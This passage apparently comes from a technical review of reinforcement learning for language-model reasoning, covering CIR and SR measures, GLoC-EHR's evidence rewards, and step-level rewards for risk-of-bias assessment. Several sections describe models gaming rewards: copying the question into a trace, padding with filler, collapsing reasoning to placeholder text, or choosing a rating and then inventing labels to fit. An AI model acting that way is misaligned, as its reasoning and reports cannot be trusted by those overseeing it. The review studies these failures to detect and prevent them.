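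Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. The reward depended only on the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before the reasoning began. In the most extreme case, a Llama model's trace for one type of puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

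They also trained a version that answered without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the measures can identify reasoning that the model doesn't need.

Answer-only training does not always have this effect. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The model probably could not solve those problems without working through them. None of the tasks was medical, but some examination questions may be more like the puzzles than the MATH problems, since the Med-RLVR policy cut its reasoning to almost nothing.

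### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples were enough to raise CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of training.

The second was to add either CIR or SR to the answer reward, with a weight of 1. To save computation, they measured CIR at only ten points in each trace. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone.

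A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, since the verifier's input would then include the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question, and scores still rose. In medicine, however, the findings are part of the question, so the ordinary version would reward reciting the case and the stricter version would delete legitimate quotations of the findings.

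CIR rises when the model reaches its conclusion later in the trace, so filler at the start could earn reward. In the example above, doubling the length of the first part would raise CIR from about 0.15 to 0.20 without improving the reasoning.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is sound. In one published trace, an SR-trained model is asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string alternate between 0 and 1. The model calculates that both possible patterns need ten swaps, then answers −1.

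### How GLoC-EHR learns to cite evidence

Of the medical systems that have undergone both kinds of test, GLoC-EHR is the closest to evidence matching. Shin and Kim built it on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. A separate network turns the coded record into vectors, which the language model receives as a 64-vector summary of the whole record and a set of up to 64 individual events. The model predicts death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

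The model first learned to imitate about 2,500 explanations from a much larger language model, which had seen both the record and the actual outcome. These examples were therefore justifications written after the fact. GRPO followed, with four outputs per case and the reward

$$R=r_{\text{ans}}+0.10\,r_{\text{fmt}}+0.15\,r_{\text{evid}}-r_{\text{len}}$$

The answer term is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The format term and the evidence term, which is the word-overlap score described earlier, also range from −1 to 1. The length penalty is at most 0.1. An output that has no valid answer, or that states the outcome as a known fact, gets a reward of −1.5, which is lower than any valid output can get.

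The evidence term covers only mention. To address support, Shin and Kim added a loss, a quantity that training reduces directly. A program strips an output down to its evidence bullets and blocks the model's access to the record. The model then predicts the outcome from the question *q* and the bullets *E*:

$$L=-\log p(y^{*}\mid q,E)$$

Here *y** is the true outcome. The program removes the reasoning prose because the model could otherwise lower the loss by stating its conclusion there.

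Shin and Kim considered using this probability as a reward but found that it would have favoured shorter evidence lists. Each extra bullet was associated with a reward 0.024 lower when the outcome had not occurred and 0.029 higher when it had. About 72% of cases had no outcome, so on average the reward fell by about 0.01 per bullet. GRPO would have compared the outputs in each group and favoured those that cited less, whereas the loss does not compare outputs.

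The loss takes the bullets as given, so it mainly trains the model to infer an outcome from them and does not directly train it to choose better ones.

| Version | AUROC with the record | AUROC from the bullets alone | Unsupported bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.658 | 0.690 | 58% |
| GRPO without the evidence reward and loss | 0.867 | 0.707 | 58% |
| GRPO without the individual events | 0.864 | 0.767 | 43% |
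| Full GLoC-EHR | 0.866 | 0.755 | 44% |

The evidence reward and loss reduced unsupported bullets and raised the AUROC of predictions made from the bullets alone from 0.707 to 0.755. The full version's bullets may be better, or it may just be better at predicting from them, since only that version was trained to do so. Giving both versions' bullets to a separate model would help to distinguish these explanations.

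Even in the full version, the evidence bullets alone predicted outcomes much less well than the record did, so the model's answer probably draws on information the bullets leave out. A version that answered directly, with no evidence or reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.873, so writing the evidence first did not help prediction.

### Masking the cited findings

Shin and Kim then tested whether the cited findings affected the answer:

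1. The model writes its evidence, reasoning and prediction as usual.
2. A program masks the cited findings among the individual events.
3. The model writes the whole output again.
4. For comparison, the program masks the same number of uncited events of similar rarity, and the model writes the output once more.

The test covered 2,062 cases. After the program masked the cited findings, the model still cited 86.3% of them, compared with 88.0% when the program masked other events. The difference was small but statistically reliable, so individual events do influence which findings the model cites. But the prediction changed in only 0.9% of cases when the program masked cited findings, and in 1.1% when it masked other events.

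In the first 500 readmission cases, masking the cited findings appeared to lower AUROC by 0.010 more than the comparison did. Shin and Kim decided in advance how to test this on 1,000 more cases, and the difference disappeared.

This doesn't show that the cited findings were irrelevant, because the masking had not really removed them. The summary of the whole record remained available, and the model kept citing most of the masked findings. A stronger test would delete each finding from the record before the network encodes it, or change its value, and generate a new output. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their matching does not show whether the model relied on a finding.

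### Checking decisions instead of mentions

Another approach is to require the model to state intermediate decisions that a program can check. Pronesti, Belz and Hou did this in *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether a flaw in a medical study could have distorted its results. They call their method verifiable process reward models, although the reward comes from fixed comparisons rather than a trained grader.

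For each type of bias, the policy works through a set of named steps and chooses a label at each. The following rules determine the risk of bias from the way a trial assigned patients to treatments. A program applies them in order and stops at the first that fits.

| Step | Labels | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study report how it randomised patients? | Reported, not reported | Not reported: moderate risk |
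| Was the method random? | Random, non-random | Non-random: high risk |
| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Unpredictable, predictable | Predictable: moderate risk |
| Were the groups unbalanced at the start? | Likely, none | Likely: high risk |

If none of the rules applies, the risk is low. Suppose a trial alternated patients between the drug and the placebo but described them as "randomly assigned". A string search would reward a trace for quoting that phrase. The trace would lose reward at the second step if it labelled the assignment "random", because alternation is not random.

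The reward adds up the scores for the steps and the final rating:

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w^{\text{name}}_t\,s^{\text{name}}_t+w^{\text{label}}_t\,s^{\text{label}}_t\big)+r_{\text{rating}}$$

The two scores for each step measure whether its name and label match the reference, and *w* is the weight on each score. If every weight is 0.5 and a correct rating adds 1, a perfect four-step trace gets a reward of 5. A trace with the correct rating but one wrong label gets 4.5, whereas an outcome reward would be the same for both.

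The comparison is mechanical, but the reference labels came from a language model. Llama 3.1 405B received each study with its correct final rating and generated labels to justify that rating. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of these traces and accepted every step and 96.7% of the labels. This result is reassuring, but the sample was small and neither checker was an expert in trial methods.

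### Results for risk of bias

Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using 16 outputs per question. CochraneForest and the first RoBBR set use studies from medical evidence reviews by the organisation Cochrane, while the second RoBBR set uses other reviews. Each cell shows accuracy, then macro F1.

| Training | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane | RoBBR, other reviews |
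|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% / 31.6 | 35.8% / 34.1 | 36.4% / 34.5 |
| Supervised | 45.1% / 36.9 | 38.6% / 32.4 | 38.3% / 31.9 |
| GRPO, rating only | 81.5% / 70.2 | 63.1% / 58.0 | 56.8% / 45.1 |
| GRPO, rating and steps | 87.9% / 76.7 | 65.2% / 58.5 | 60.7% / 47.2 |

The step reward raised F1 on every set, by 6.5 points on CochraneForest but only 0.5 and 2.1 on the other two. The training data came partly from CochraneForest and an extension of it, so some of the test studies may also have been in the training set. That could explain why accuracy was so much higher on CochraneForest, so the RoBBR results are probably a better guide.

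On CochraneForest, rewarding only the names of the steps along with the rating gave an accuracy of 83.1%, so most of the improvement came from checking the names. The full step reward without the rating reward reached only 40.2%. Two versions that used language models to grade the steps scored 78.2% and 76.8%. Both did worse than training with the rating alone, although the paper describes them as an improvement on it.

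Pronesti and colleagues also measured coherence, the share of outputs whose final rating follows from the model's own labels. It was 89.5% for their model, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B. They report that 75.0% of outputs were both coherent and correct. These figures don't fit the reported accuracy of 87.9%, because accuracy could be at most 85.5% even if every incoherent output had the right rating. The measurements may come from different runs.

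Checking whether the labels fit the rating comes closer than string matching to testing whether the model used a finding, but it doesn't show that the labels led to the rating. The model could choose a rating first and then fill in labels that fit. A developer could prevent this by having the program calculate the rating from the labels. The model could still choose a label for a bad reason, since the reward ignores the explanation it writes under each step.

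### Medical tasks with explicit rules

Pronesti and colleagues tested only risk-of-bias assessment, and they acknowledge that tasks without well-defined steps may not benefit. A suitable task needs a short series of decisions, a few possible labels for each, and a published rule that turns the labels into an answer. Good candidates include:

- staging a cancer from its size and spread
- calculating a clinical risk score
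- adjusting a drug dose for kidney function
- applying diagnostic criteria with numerical thresholds

The heart failure case fits the last of these. A program could check that the policy labels an NT-proBNP of 900 as above the threshold of 125, and an ejection fraction of 60% as preserved. The program could then reject the claim that the ejection fraction rules out heart failure. An exact search for the finding would reward that claim.

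Even when a rule is clear, people may disagree about its inputs. Reviewers may disagree about whether an imbalance between two groups is likely to matter, and doctors about whether a patient's breathlessness comes from the heart. Choosing between diagnoses with overlapping symptoms, or treating a patient whose diseases call for conflicting drugs, usually involves weighing findings in ways no published rule fully specifies. For those tasks, a developer could use rules for the parts they cover, such as a dose limit, but would need clinicians or a semantic grader to judge the rest.
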